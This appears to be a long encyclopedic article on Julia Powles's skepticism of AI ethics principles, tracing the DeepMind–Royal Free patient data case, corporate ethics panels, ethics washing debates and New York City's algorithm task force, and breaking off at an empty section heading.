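# Julia Powles's skepticism of AI ethics principles and industry self-regulation

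## Julia Powles and the rise of AI ethics codes

Julia Powles is an Australian legal scholar who studies privacy, intellectual property, and the law and politics of data and artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2025 she has been executive director of the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). She criticizes the voluntary approach to governing AI, in which companies and governments publish lists of values, appoint advisers and promise to behave well. Powles argues that these arrangements substitute for enforceable law and public accountability, and that public authorities should decide which systems may go into use.

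Powles has written little on the subject. Her work on it runs from a 2017 study of a hospital data deal to a 2024 article on Australian policy. Over roughly the same years, AI ethics grew from an academic specialty into a topic on which most large technology companies and many governments had a document.

### Career and public roles

Powles studied genetics, biophysics and law in Australia, according to Stanford PACS's *Julia Powles* page. The earliest publication listed on UCLA School of Law's *Julia Powles* page is a 2006 paper in plant physiology. She later took a master's degree in law at Oxford and, in 2015, a doctorate at Cambridge. She has worked for an Australian law firm, the Guardian, and the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright.

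Two of those jobs influenced her later argument. In "AI and Power", a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York in May 2018, Powles admitted that as a journalist she had sometimes pitched stories as if algorithms already ran everything, which she thought helped make crude statistical tools look inevitable. She also recalled the diplomats she had watched at the intellectual property agency. They were keen to regulate the internet to protect copyright, then crossed the street to another UN body and warned that regulation would hand the internet to Russia and China. The experience made her doubt people who say that states cannot control a technology.

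After research posts at Cambridge, New York University and Cornell Tech, Powles returned to the University of Western Australia (UWA) in Perth in 2019. In 2020 she became founding director of its Tech & Policy Lab, which opened with $4.8 million from the Minderoo Foundation, a private Australian philanthropy. UWA's *New tech and policy lab to tackle biggest challenges* (2020) quotes her as saying at the launch that governments had let the most powerful companies operate in "a state of exception" from law. She ran the lab until she left for UCLA in 2025.

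Powles has also sat on advisory bodies of the kind she questions. The University of Western Australia's *Julia Powles* page lists about a dozen such roles, including rapporteur to a Council of Europe expert committee on AI and human rights in 2018 and member of Australia's National Robotics Strategy Advisory Committee from 2022 to 2024. The most awkward for her argument is her role on the Think Tank on Responsible AI, also from 2022 to 2024. The National AI Centre, a government-funded body that promotes the use of AI in Australian business, convened the think tank. *Think Tanks to create paths to responsible and inclusive AI in business* (Trend, 2022) describes its job as delivering "gold standard principles, tools, and practices" for companies. Her fellow members included staff of Google, IBM, Amazon's cloud business and Salesforce, the chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, and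 the national Human Rights Commissioner. Brookes reported in *Google made founding partner of CSIRO's National AI Centre* that Google was also the centre's first founding partner.

Four years earlier, Powles had complained that forums of this sort bring lobbyists "direct to the negotiating table". She could join one without contradicting herself, since an adviser can press for law from inside, and a membership list doesn't show who argued for what. But when she wrote in 2024 about the weakness of Australia's voluntary guidance, she had spent two years on a panel set up to produce more of it.

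Powles has also taken part in AI ethics as an academic field. She was one of four program co-chairs of the 2020 conference on AI, Ethics and Society, which two scientific associations for computing and AI run together. The preface by Markham, Powles and colleagues (2020), in *Proceedings Abstract*, lists "effective modes of regulation, accountability, sanctions" among the field's concerns, alongside the more familiar ones of privacy and bias.

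### Principles, boards and self-regulation

AI ethics principles are short lists of values, such as fairness and transparency, that a company or government says should guide AI, with no penalty for ignoring them. Google published a set in 2018. Under the first principle, which the website AI Myths reproduces, Google will weigh social and economic factors and proceed "where we believe that the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks". Nobody outside Google has to agree with its estimate, and the principle gives people who bear the risk no way to appeal.

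An ethics board is a panel that a company appoints to advise on or review its own conduct. In the spring of 2019, Google announced an outside ethics council on AI that had no power to veto projects. Its membership immediately caused a dispute, and Google dissolved the council after about a week.

Self-regulation is the wider arrangement in which companies write, apply and check their own rules. In those years Google, for example, drafted its own principles, judged its products against them, and picked the outsiders who were to advise it.

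Companies sometimes set norms through multi-stakeholder bodies, together with civil society groups and sometimes governments. In 2018, Powles singled out one such body, the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had founded in 2016.

Binding law differs from all of these because a public authority makes the rules and a regulator or court can forbid, punish or order redress. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's global revenue, while no AI ethics code carries a comparable penalty.

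### The wave of guidelines

The concern behind AI ethics codes predates them. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) begins its account in 2013, when the word "tech-lash" came into use for public anger at Silicon Valley. That year, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney published evidence of racial discrimination in online ad delivery. Other researchers were finding that machine-learning systems trained on records of past decisions repeat the discrimination in those records. Workshops and conferences on fairness followed, and technology companies funded much of the research from the start.

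Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched for ethical principles and guidelines for AI and found 84 sets, 88 percent of them released after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

No principle appeared in all 84. Five appeared in more than half:

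| Principle | Documents (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

The issuers agreed less than they appear to in the table. Jobin and colleagues found that they meant different things by the same words and recommended different ways of acting on them. To improve transparency, for example, data protection offices and nonprofits were the main proponents of audits of AI systems, while proposals for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. A company and its critics could therefore both endorse "transparency" and still disagree about whether the company should be audited.

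Businesses produced 23 of the 84 documents, a little over a quarter, including four from industry alliances, though people often cite the total as a count of corporate promises. The list also includes a House of Lords report, a declaration by Amnesty International and Access Now on equality in machine learning, and several reports from the AI Now Institute, a research group that is a prominent critic of the industry. Governments were writing non-binding principles at almost the same rate as companies, so the wave was not simply a corporate maneuver. This matters for Powles, who later criticized a government's list of principles.

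The timing of the rush is harder to explain. AI Myths suggests, only as a possibility, that enthusiasm and money for principles arrived together with the fear of regulation. Public scandals over AI products in 2015 and 2016 would also explain much of the timing.

### How the charge of ethics washing arose

Ethics washing means using talk of ethics to look responsible and to delay or avoid regulation. Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) is an early and much-cited criticism of the practice. Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, credits the phrase to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge on May 29, 2018. Wagner thought policy makers who could not or would not regulate were turning to ethics as an easier alternative. In this setting, he wrote, ethics "is the new 'industry self-regulation.'"

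Wagner described a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethical the company was and blamed the British government for the unlawful sharing of 1.6 million people's health data. He cited Powles and her co-author Hal Hodson for the facts about the data sharing.

His other example was the European Commission, which had promised ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why the Commission did not simply apply the Charter. People can claim the rights in the Charter, but once officials restate a right as an ethical guideline, a company that violates it faces no legal action, at least until violations become so frequent and public that the Commission decides to legislate. Wagner listed six conditions under which an ethical framework could be taken seriously, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement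 of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law.

Those European guidelines made the charge famous. The Commission had a group of 52 experts draft them, and one member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, publicly criticized the process. In slides that the European Parliament (2019) posted from a panel that March, he defined ethics washing as organizing ethical debates to delay, avoid or substitute for regulation. He counted 23 company representatives and four philosophers in the group.

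*No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando were assigned to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. Their candidates included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring and automated facial identification. Industry members pressed for the term to be removed, and the final text contained neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". The account relies largely on Metzinger and Ursula Pachl, a consumer advocate in the group. Pachl blamed the head of a lobby association, who declined to comment. Metzinger considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, but in an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he also called them "a compromise of which I am not proud".

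The episode is good evidence that companies with seats on a drafting committee can weaken what it drafts. It is weaker evidence of ethics washing as Metzinger defined it, because his definition depends on a company's purpose, and a company may oppose a red line without wanting to stall the whole debate. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti agreed that companies were using the language of ethics to support deregulation, but objected to critics who had come to treat moral philosophy itself as a form of public relations.

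Powles herself used the word "diversion" in 2018, and most of her argument does not depend on companies' motives. A code with no legal force gives the public the same protection whether the company adopting it is sincere or cynical.

### The argument in four steps

Powles makes her case in pieces, across several texts. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Promises without legal force do not bind the companies that make them. Powles and Yusoff (2024), in *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, write that Australia's eight voluntary AI ethics principles have "no real hold" on the organizations that develop and deploy AI. The claim would be in trouble if companies regularly gave up profitable products because of their own codes.

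2. Reviewers whom a company chooses are not independent of it. The natural test is the panel that DeepMind appointed to review its health work. In her 2018 talk Powles voiced a related worry about academic computer scientists with half-time jobs at technology companies, an arrangement that she thought people would find very difficult to accept in health research.

3. Talk about ethics shifts attention away from who holds power. Powles told her 2018 audience, at the end of a day of discussion about AI, that nobody had yet mentioned the major companies developing it. Powles and Nissenbaum, in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from December of that year, made a similar complaint about research on computational fairness.

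4. Public law must therefore decide what companies may build and use. In 2018 Powles suggested something like the US Food and Drug Administration for systems that affect people's life chances. By 2024 her model was the Australian regulator that must approve every dealing with genetically modified organisms. Both are forms of prior approval, a rule that a product may not be used until a regulator has assessed and permitted it.

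The conclusion also assumes that a public regulator would resist pressure better than a company's own panel does. Powles said in 2018 that the main reason to distrust regulation by states is that companies lobby them, and replied that multi-stakeholder bodies only include the lobbyists in the decision-making. That is a fair point against those bodies, but it does not show that a regulator would be any safer from lobbying. That depends on how a government designs and funds the regulator, and Powles and Yusoff discuss its design in 2024.

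Of these texts, only the 2024 article by Powles and Haris Yusoff, her research associate at the UWA lab, is directly about a list of AI ethics principles. It is a four-minute read, first published in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public. Powles and Yusoff assert that the principles do not constrain companies, but they give no example of a company that ignored them. The longest text, the 2017 paper with Hodson, *Google DeepMind and Healthcare in an Age of Algorithms*, investigates in detail how one firm obtained patient records, and the rules at issue are those of data protection and medical confidentiality. Powles and Hodson followed it in 2018 with a reply to the company's response. The 2018 talk and essay are short and general. A 2023 book chapter, *The Corporate Culpability of Big Tech*, deals with technology companies' legal blame for misconduct.

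## 2015 to 2019: DeepMind's hospital data deal and its own review panel

Powles's distrust of reviewers chosen by the company they review goes back to a deal between DeepMind, the London AI company Google bought in 2014, and a group of public hospitals. In July 2015, clinicians at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust asked DeepMind for software to help detect acute kidney injury. The condition is a sudden loss of kidney function with few or no early symptoms, and contributes to about 40,000 deaths a year in the United Kingdom. DeepMind built Streams, a phone app that alerted clinicians when a blood test pointed to kidney damage. The app contained no AI and relied on a formula that the National Health Service (NHS) had already published.

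Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, reconstructed the first year of the deal from contracts, public statements and freedom of information requests. Hodson was not a detached observer, since he had broken the story as a reporter for New Scientist.

### The agreement and the transfer

Google UK and the trust signed an eight-page information sharing agreement on September 29, 2015. According to the patient privacy group medConfidential (2016), the "cofounder and head of applied AI" signed for Google. Mustafa Suleyman held that post at DeepMind.

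On October 8, after fixing the terms of the deal, the parties began a privacy impact assessment, a study of the risks to people whose data an organization wants to use. It did not cover the historical records or the patients who would never have the kidney test. Nobody asked or told the patients before records began to move to servers operated for DeepMind on November 18. The records identified about 1.6 million patients by name and included every admission and discharge over more than five years and the results of every blood test.

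The parties had not consulted the data protection regulator, the health research authority or the medical devices regulator. Their only dealing with an outside body before the transfer was a security self-assessment that DeepMind completed, as some 1,500 other organizations had done. NHS Digital, which required the form, reviewed it in December, after the data had moved. The form covered computer security, not whether DeepMind should have the records.

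DeepMind announced Streams on February 24, 2016, without mentioning how much data it held. New Scientist published the details on April 29. Powles and Hodson then compared what the company was telling the public with what it had signed:

| Public assurance | 2015 agreement |
|---|---|
| The data served an app for kidney injury | Also allowed tools for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems" |
| The app used no AI for the moment | No limit on using AI on the data |
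| DeepMind would never link the data to Google accounts, products or services | No clause to that effect, and Google UK was the signing party |

Powles and Hodson wrote that they had no reason to doubt DeepMind's sincerity, but objected that its promises had little or no legal foundation. The contrast in the first row is weaker than it looks, because Suleyman had told the Guardian at the launch that DeepMind hoped to add alerts for other conditions, such as sepsis.

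### Direct care, controllers and processors

A British hospital may share a patient's record with the people treating that patient without asking the patient first. Under the rules, this is direct care and consent is implied, as when a surgeon hands a patient over to a nurse. A hospital needs explicit consent or special approval to use identifiable records for research or for planning services. The Royal Free had neither, so it had to justify the entire transfer to DeepMind as direct care.

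Powles and Hodson thought this was impossible. By the trust's own figure, kidney injury affects "more than one in six" inpatients, so as many as five sixths might never need the app. The data also covered people who had never had the blood test, had left the hospital years before, or had died. They argued that if a patient's possible future need was enough, DeepMind could hold the records of everyone in the NHS.

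DeepMind answered in a letter that the journal's editor reprinted in Kun (2018), *Editorial DeepMind*. It had the stronger medical argument. DeepMind argued that hospitals cannot know in advance whose kidneys will fail, which is why every electronic record system keeps old records. Powles and Hodson had given broken bones as an example of irrelevant data, but DeepMind pointed out that a quarter of elderly patients with a hip fracture develop acute kidney injury.

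Fiona Caldicott, who advised the government on patient confidentiality as National Data Guardian, wrote in *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016) that clinicians were not yet using Streams to treat anyone. The trust had only tested a prototype, which does not count as care, so implied consent could not justify the transfer, however useful the old records might later become. Powles and Hodson put more weight on this point in their published reply to DeepMind, where they said the processing had no valid legal basis from November 2015 until at least January 2017, when the hospital began to use the app.

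The other dispute was about who was responsible for the transfer. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor acts only on the controller's instructions. The controller carries the main legal duties and is liable for damages. The agreement named the trust as controller and DeepMind as processor.

Powles and Hodson argued that the parties could not settle whether DeepMind was a data processor or a joint controller by choosing a label. DeepMind stored and structured the data and applied expertise that the hospital trust lacked, so it was arguably a joint controller. They cited an example from the regulator's guidance in which a car rental firm hires a tracking company to help recover its cars. The rental firm sets the purpose, but the tracking company is more than a processor because it uses its own secret methods to decide what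 data to collect and how to analyze it. If DeepMind was in the same position, it shared the blame for an unlawful transfer. Otherwise, the trust alone was responsible.

### The case against the nine reviewers

When DeepMind announced Streams, it also announced a panel of nine "independent reviewers" to scrutinize its work with the NHS. They were prominent people in medicine, technology and public life, including Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, who became chair. Research Professional News later reported that DeepMind had created the panel in response to concerns about data, but the announcement came two months before the New Scientist story.

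Powles and Hodson agreed that AI in health care needs oversight, but considered a panel of this kind "far from adequate in itself". DeepMind had chosen the members itself, so they were unlikely to hold views fundamentally at odds with the company's. They took no salary, but arguably gained in reputation from their association with a successful technology company. Once they had joined, they would find it awkward to denounce the whole arrangement with the Royal Free. The panel first met in June 2016, and by the end of January 2017 it had published no minutes and no member had voiced a concern in public.

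They wrote that the panel would at best supplement outside regulators, because its members could see internal data and security arrangements that outsiders could not. At worst, people would assume that somebody was already watching, which would leave "a vacuum around truly independent and rightly skeptical critique".

DeepMind and the trust presented the panel as a reassurance. They announced a new five-year partnership in November 2016, when the data protection regulator was still investigating the old one and the panel had not yet published anything. According to Digital Health's *Google DeepMind and Royal Free in five-year deal* (2016), the trust promised an "unprecedented level" of audit that included the panel's nine reviewers, and Suleyman used nearly the same words.

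### DeepMind's 47 objections and the regulator's ruling

DeepMind complained to the journal on May 15, 2017. DeepMind's clinical lead, Dominic King, and five colleagues and advisers called the paper "a wholly inaccurate representation of the company's activities and intent" and listed 47 objections, 37 about alleged errors or unsupported statements and ten about the journal's guidelines. One of the ten was that only 28 of the paper's 102 references were to academic publications. Kun answered that the guidelines were not rigid rules, stood by the decision to publish, and printed both sides in full.

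Several of the alleged errors are differences of opinion. For example, Powles and Hodson had called Google's interest in NHS data ambiguous, and King's team marked this "factually incorrect" because DeepMind had explained itself in talks and blog posts. Powles and Hodson replied that DeepMind was refuting accusations they had never made, such as secret misuse of records, and avoiding their complaint that the contract did too little to prevent misuse. DeepMind also objected that they had relied on an agreement replaced in November 2016. To Powles and Hodson, the early replacement suggested that the original had been untenable.

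On July 3, 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act and that patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records (*Royal Free*, 2017). The ICO asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit. It could have fined the trust up to £500,000 but did not. The law firm A&O Shearman noted in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* that Streams could keep using the data while the trust fixed the problems.

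The Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, made no finding against DeepMind in her ruling because she regarded the company as a processor. Powles and Hodson complained that she had accepted the label without testing it. Caldicott had also thought that parts of the contract read like an agreement between two controllers. But Denham was the only regulator with the power to decide the question, and she had rejected their view.

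On the day of the ruling, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that the 2015 agreement should have been more detailed and that not publicizing the work had been a mistake. Powles and Hodson had already made both criticisms in their paper, which King had called wholly inaccurate seven weeks before the ruling.

### What the panel found

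The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) published its first report that same week. Suleyman had personally appointed each member and wrote that he wanted people who would "yell at us". The panel's working conditions were better than Powles and Hodson had feared. Members had signed no secrecy agreements and were free to speak to the press. They hired their own experts with DeepMind's money, and the company covered the difference when they spent £59,315 against a budget of £50,000.

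The reviewers were only mildly critical. They criticized the lack of clarity in the 2015 agreement, which the parties had already replaced, and faulted DeepMind for doing too little to explain its links with Google to the public. The security consultants they hired found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, none of them serious. Powles and Hodson had thought such a panel might usefully provide inside checks of this kind.

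The reviewers called the use of Royal Free data the most important question before them, but did not say whether the transfer was lawful. They commissioned a legal opinion, which concluded that DeepMind was only a data processor and had not breached confidence. Any breach during testing was therefore the trust's responsibility, and the panel had no role in reviewing the trust. This limit came from the panel's remit and the legal advice, not its members' loyalties, so even a panel hostile to DeepMind could have left the question unanswered.

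The second report, by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), was sharper. In June 2018 the reviewers asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet, which owned both Google and DeepMind, ordered it to break a promise. They urged it to entrench its separation from Alphabet and to find ways to make its public commitments reliable even where no law enforced them. They also asked what DeepMind meant by stating on its website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", since one of its research projects was going to use Google's cloud.

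Powles and Hodson had expected too little of the panel. It had identified the weakness in DeepMind's promises that Powles considered most serious. It also hadn't silenced outside critics, as medConfidential, Caldicott and Powles all kept up their criticism while it sat. But the panel could only make recommendations. According to the same report, the reviewers had agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual review. The report also records that the final decision on new members would rest with DeepMind's head of applied AI, the title held by the person who had signed the 2015 agreement.

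### Streams moves to Google

On November 13, 2018, five months after the panel's warning, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. DeepMind also closed the panel. The company said the panel had been designed for a British business and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international one, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*.

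Powles reacted the same day in a tweet reproduced by Gizmodo. She wrote that DeepMind had promised never to connect people's health data to Google and had now announced "exactly that". "This isn't transparency, it's trust demolition", she wrote. In comments carried by BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, she said she had always called the promise meaningless without a contract behind it, "and now we have proof."

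DeepMind maintained that nothing was changing for patients' data, Healthcare Innovation reported in *Health privacy advocates worry DeepMind will break its promise*. Huppert, who had by then stepped down as chair, also defended the move, telling the press that the data would stay "under the strict control of the NHS hospitals" and that he was confident Google would handle it judiciously.

The two sides were partly talking about different things. Google did take over the business that processed the records, which most patients who had heard the promise would have considered a breach. But there is no evidence that anyone merged the records with Google accounts or used them for advertising, and the tweet does not clearly distinguish the takeover from those uses. By 2018 the hospitals also had more than promises to rely on, as the panel had found clear restrictions on DeepMind's use of data in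 every contract it reviewed. Those contracts had some force, because Google needed new agreements with the hospitals. The Royal Free London's *Statement re DeepMind data processing agreement during testing phase Streams app* records that the trust moved its agreements to Google Health UK in September 2019. Another trust, Yeovil, declined to transfer, according to IT Pro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*.

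This supports Powles's general argument more than her tweet did. The hospitals could refuse the move because they had contracts. The reviewers had good access and had given the right warning, but they had no say in the move or in the decision to abolish their panel.

### Could a better board have worked?

DeepMind had two other ethics bodies. Its founders had asked Google for an ethics board as a condition of the company's sale in 2014, but neither company named the board's members. In October 2017 DeepMind added Ethics & Society, a unit that researched the social effects of AI with outside fellows and had no authority over products. Of the three bodies, only the health panel published reviews of the company's work.

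Google's short-lived AI council of 2019 never met. Its eight members included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her over her positions on transgender rights and immigration, and another member withdrew. Because the council reviewed nothing, the episode is little evidence of whether reviewers go easy on a company that chose them. But Google alone had picked the members, and it could end the council as soon as it became an embarrassment.

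Defenders of ethics boards can answer that these were badly designed. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier treat such failures as design problems and ask what a board is responsible for, what legal form it has, who sits on it, whether its decisions bind the company and what resources it gets. DeepMind's panel did well on resources and badly on legal form and binding power. A company could correct both weaknesses. Meta, for example, funds its Oversight Board through a trust and has committed to following the board's rulings on individual posts.

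This is a good answer to the claim that a company's board can never restrain it. A board with a veto and secure funding might have delayed the Streams move until Google had put DeepMind's promises into its contracts. But the company still decides whether to create such a board and which questions it considers. Meta gave its board the final say on individual posts but kept control of product design. Companies will most readily give a board real power where it restricts them least, while a law applies whether or not they agree to it.

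### The law that already applied

The Royal Free case is also awkward for Powles because binding law was in place throughout. Data protection law, medical confidentiality and medical device rules all applied in 2015, and a public hospital broke the law before DeepMind's panel existed. Powles and Hodson knew this and also blamed the regulators for "inexcusable institutional delay".

Campaigners at medConfidential first complained in June 2016, according to the group's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017). The ruling came 13 months later, almost 20 months after the data transfers began. Caldicott wanted the trust to consider taking the records back, but she had no statutory power to give formal advice. She wrote to the regulator in October 2016 and to the trust only in December. Between the two letters, the trust signed its new deal with DeepMind.

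The law was also unclear. In 2018, an audit by the law firm Linklaters concluded that the hospital's use of Streams was now lawful. But Denham (2018), in *Common law duty of confidentiality*, then asked Caldicott for her views on how the audit had treated confidentiality. Nearly three years after the transfer, Denham said she knew of no guidance on how hospitals could adopt such technology without breaching confidentiality. Powles later proposed requiring the regulator's approval before data is transferred.

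Patients fared no better in court. Pitt-Payne and Kosmin (2024) recount that Andrew Prismall sued Google UK and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people over the original transfer and the data feed that continued until September 2017. *Representative action struck out given need for individualised assessment*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that he first sued under data protection law. He had to start again with a claim for misuse of private information after the UK Supreme Court blocked mass data protection claims in another case against Google.

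In a representative action, one person can sue for a whole class without each member signing up, but only if all have the "same interest". Some of the 1.6 million patients' records contained a single routine visit, and others years of sensitive treatment, so Prismall's lawyers had to argue only what was true of every patient. The High Court held that this claim had no realistic prospect of success, and on December 11, 2024 the Court of Appeal agreed. It said such a claim "is always going to be very difficult to bring" (quoted in Evans, 2024, *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*). Barristers at 5 Essex Chambers expect few if any more attempts (*End of the road for representative information law claims*, 2025).

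The courts did not decide whether a patient with a sensitive record had a good claim against DeepMind. Such a patient could have sued alone, but few people would risk the cost of a case against Google when the award would probably have been small.

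## 2017 to 2019: Why Powles calls ethics debates and bias fixes diversions

While the DeepMind dispute was still going on, Powles took up the wider question of why so many discussions of AI never address the companies that build it. In her May 2018 talk, she blamed five "seductive diversions", which she labeled philosophical, rhetorical, existential, procedural and inversionary. She suspected that people avoid the harder questions because these are uncomfortable and, as she had seen in universities, difficult to get funded.

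### Trolley problems, recipes and robots

Her example of a philosophical diversion was the trolley problem, in which someone must choose which of two groups a runaway vehicle will kill. Powles thought academics liked such "parlor game problems" because a toy world is easier to deal with than one with powerful companies in it. She made an exception for philosophy that leads to rules. Carissa Véliz had spoken earlier that day about what an AI would need to be a moral agent, and Powles supported asking that kind of question.

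Powles sees abstract vocabulary as a rhetorical diversion. New York City had just announced a task force on the algorithms its agencies use, and experts told her the task force would help people understand those algorithms. When she asked them what an algorithm was, they said it was "sort of like a recipe". She replied that people don't need to be educated about being "shafted" by a system, and that terms like "automated decision-making systems" separate the conversation from the people affected.

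The existential diversion is the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Powles thought the subject was comfortable because nobody has to be proved right in their lifetime. She also complained that the debate overlooks the companies and wealthy individuals who take part in it. She did not argue that superintelligence was impossible.

Powles did not define the inversionary diversion, but in her main example, face recognition, a criticism of the technology becomes a reason to build more of it. Her other example was that when anyone proposes regulating AI in the West, somebody asks whether China will get ahead, which moves the conversation from what a government can control to what it can't.

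### The Partnership on AI and the procedural diversion

The procedural diversion is the most relevant to self-regulation. Another speaker, Wendell Wallach, had called for multi-stakeholder solutions, and Powles cited the Partnership on AI as an example of these in practice. Supporters of such bodies say that AI is too sophisticated to govern without the companies, and that states do not build technology. Powles answered that states regulate cars, drugs and food without building them either.

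She thought that these bodies, despite their promise, weaken governments' authority over a subject and do nothing substantive themselves. They give seats to companies and to civil society groups that nobody may have chosen to represent the public, and the participants are then too worried about keeping the process open to everyone to do more. Powles believed that internet governance had gone this way, at the expense of public institutions that might have regulated privacy or restrained state surveillance. She expected the Partnership to end the same way, in "the self-canceling noise of participation".

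Powles named no decision that an internet body had blocked or weakened, so the comparison rests on her own observation. The history is also more mixed than she allowed. The Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting under the United Nations, fits her description because it has no power to decide anything. But ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, also has a multi-stakeholder structure, and it makes rules and enforces them through contracts, a power with no equivalent at the Partnership on AI.

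The Partnership has done some substantive work, such as publishing ten requirements in 2019 for the risk assessment tools that American criminal courts use, but it could not make any court or member company follow them. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned the next year, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. This is close to what Powles had predicted, although it is the view of one disappointed member.

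### New York City's algorithm task force

Powles mentioned the New York task force only for its vocabulary. Its history is a better example of a procedural fix, which offers a process instead of deciding what is allowed. She had followed the task force from the start and wrote about it for the New Yorker in *New York City's Bold, Flawed Attempt to Make Algorithms Accountable* (2017).

James Vacca, a New York City Council member from the Bronx, could not get his local police precinct to explain the formula behind its staffing. In August 2017 he introduced a bill of about a hundred words. The bill would require any agency that used an automated system to allocate policing, penalties or services to publish the source code and show how the system performed on data that New Yorkers submitted.

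Powles testified at the council's hearing that October with two Cornell Tech colleagues, Helen Nissenbaum and Thomas Ristenpart. City officials feared that publication would create security risks and let people game the systems, while technology companies objected to revealing trade secrets. As a compromise, the three academics proposed publishing less than the full source code but more about the data behind each system. They also warned the committee about "broad and baseless" claims to corporate secrecy.

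The city's administration was not persuaded. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a critical history published by the AI Now Institute, describes a middle version that the administration also rejected. That draft would have required the mayor to list publicly every automated system in use and its purpose, and to publish either a plan for releasing technical information or the reasons for withholding it.

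In December 2017 the council voted 47 to 0 for a reduced bill that created a task force. Under the law, New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018), the task force was to make recommendations on six subjects, including how to explain a decision to the person affected, how to detect discrimination and what to publish. The subjects did not include whether the city should use a particular system at all. Agencies did not have to follow the recommendations or disclose proprietary information.

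Powles wrote in the New Yorker that the task force's main weakness was its dependence on voluntary disclosure, which made its job "Herculean, or perhaps Sisyphean". She also thought the city was wasting its buying power. A spokeswoman for the mayor, Bill de Blasio, had told her that publishing a contractor's proprietary information would break the contract and scare off other companies. But Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, pointed out to Powles that New York is the biggest customer many of these vendors will ever get. Even so, Powles expected the task force to have "a significant impact, nationally and internationally".

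Powles was right about disclosure but too hopeful about the impact. By April 2019, almost a year after de Blasio appointed the task force, its members had not agreed on what an automated decision system was and had not examined any that the city used. Richardson recounts that the chairs told the council the city had no plans to produce a list of these systems. Cahn (2019), a lawyer who served on the task force, testified that city officials repeatedly asked members to approve plans and wording the officials had already settled.

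The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) published its final report that November. The members still hadn't agreed on a definition of an automated decision system, and the one in the law was so broad that it arguably covered spreadsheets and internet searches. They had eventually reviewed four systems, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. They recommended a central office to guide agencies. Some members wanted the office to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, so the report left those powers out. The members acknowledged that they had sometimes chosen more general recommendations over specific ones to reach consensus.

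De Blasio responded by creating the post of algorithms management and policy officer. In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), Richardson dismissed the post as an attempt to look as if the city had done something. The city cut the post in 2022 under the next mayor, Eric Adams, according to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025).

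All this fits Powles's complaint about process, except that city officials were mainly the ones who withheld the information after companies had argued against the first bill. This poses a problem for her argument for public control, because a city can be as reluctant as a company to let outsiders examine its systems. The long dispute over definitions also complicates her remark about recipes. She found the experts' definitions empty, but a law on automated systems needs a definition to settle which systems it covers.

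A binding rule achieved more. A week after the task force reported, council member Peter Koo introduced a bill that became Local Law 35, which requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. They disclosed 31 tools for 2022 and 86 for 2025, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). One tool ranks open child welfare investigations by the predicted risk of severe harm to help reviewers choose which cases to check, since they can check only about 3,000 of 50,000 a year.

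The public can now learn that such a tool exists, which the task force never achieved, but a reporting duty does not stop an agency from using any tool. In November 2025 the council voted 48 to 0 for a bill to create an office that would assess tools before agencies deploy them (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 199*, 2024). McDonough (2026) reports in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* that a state audit in August 2026 found the city had still only partially implemented recommendations from 2023 on its use of AI.

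### Face recognition and the trouble with better accuracy

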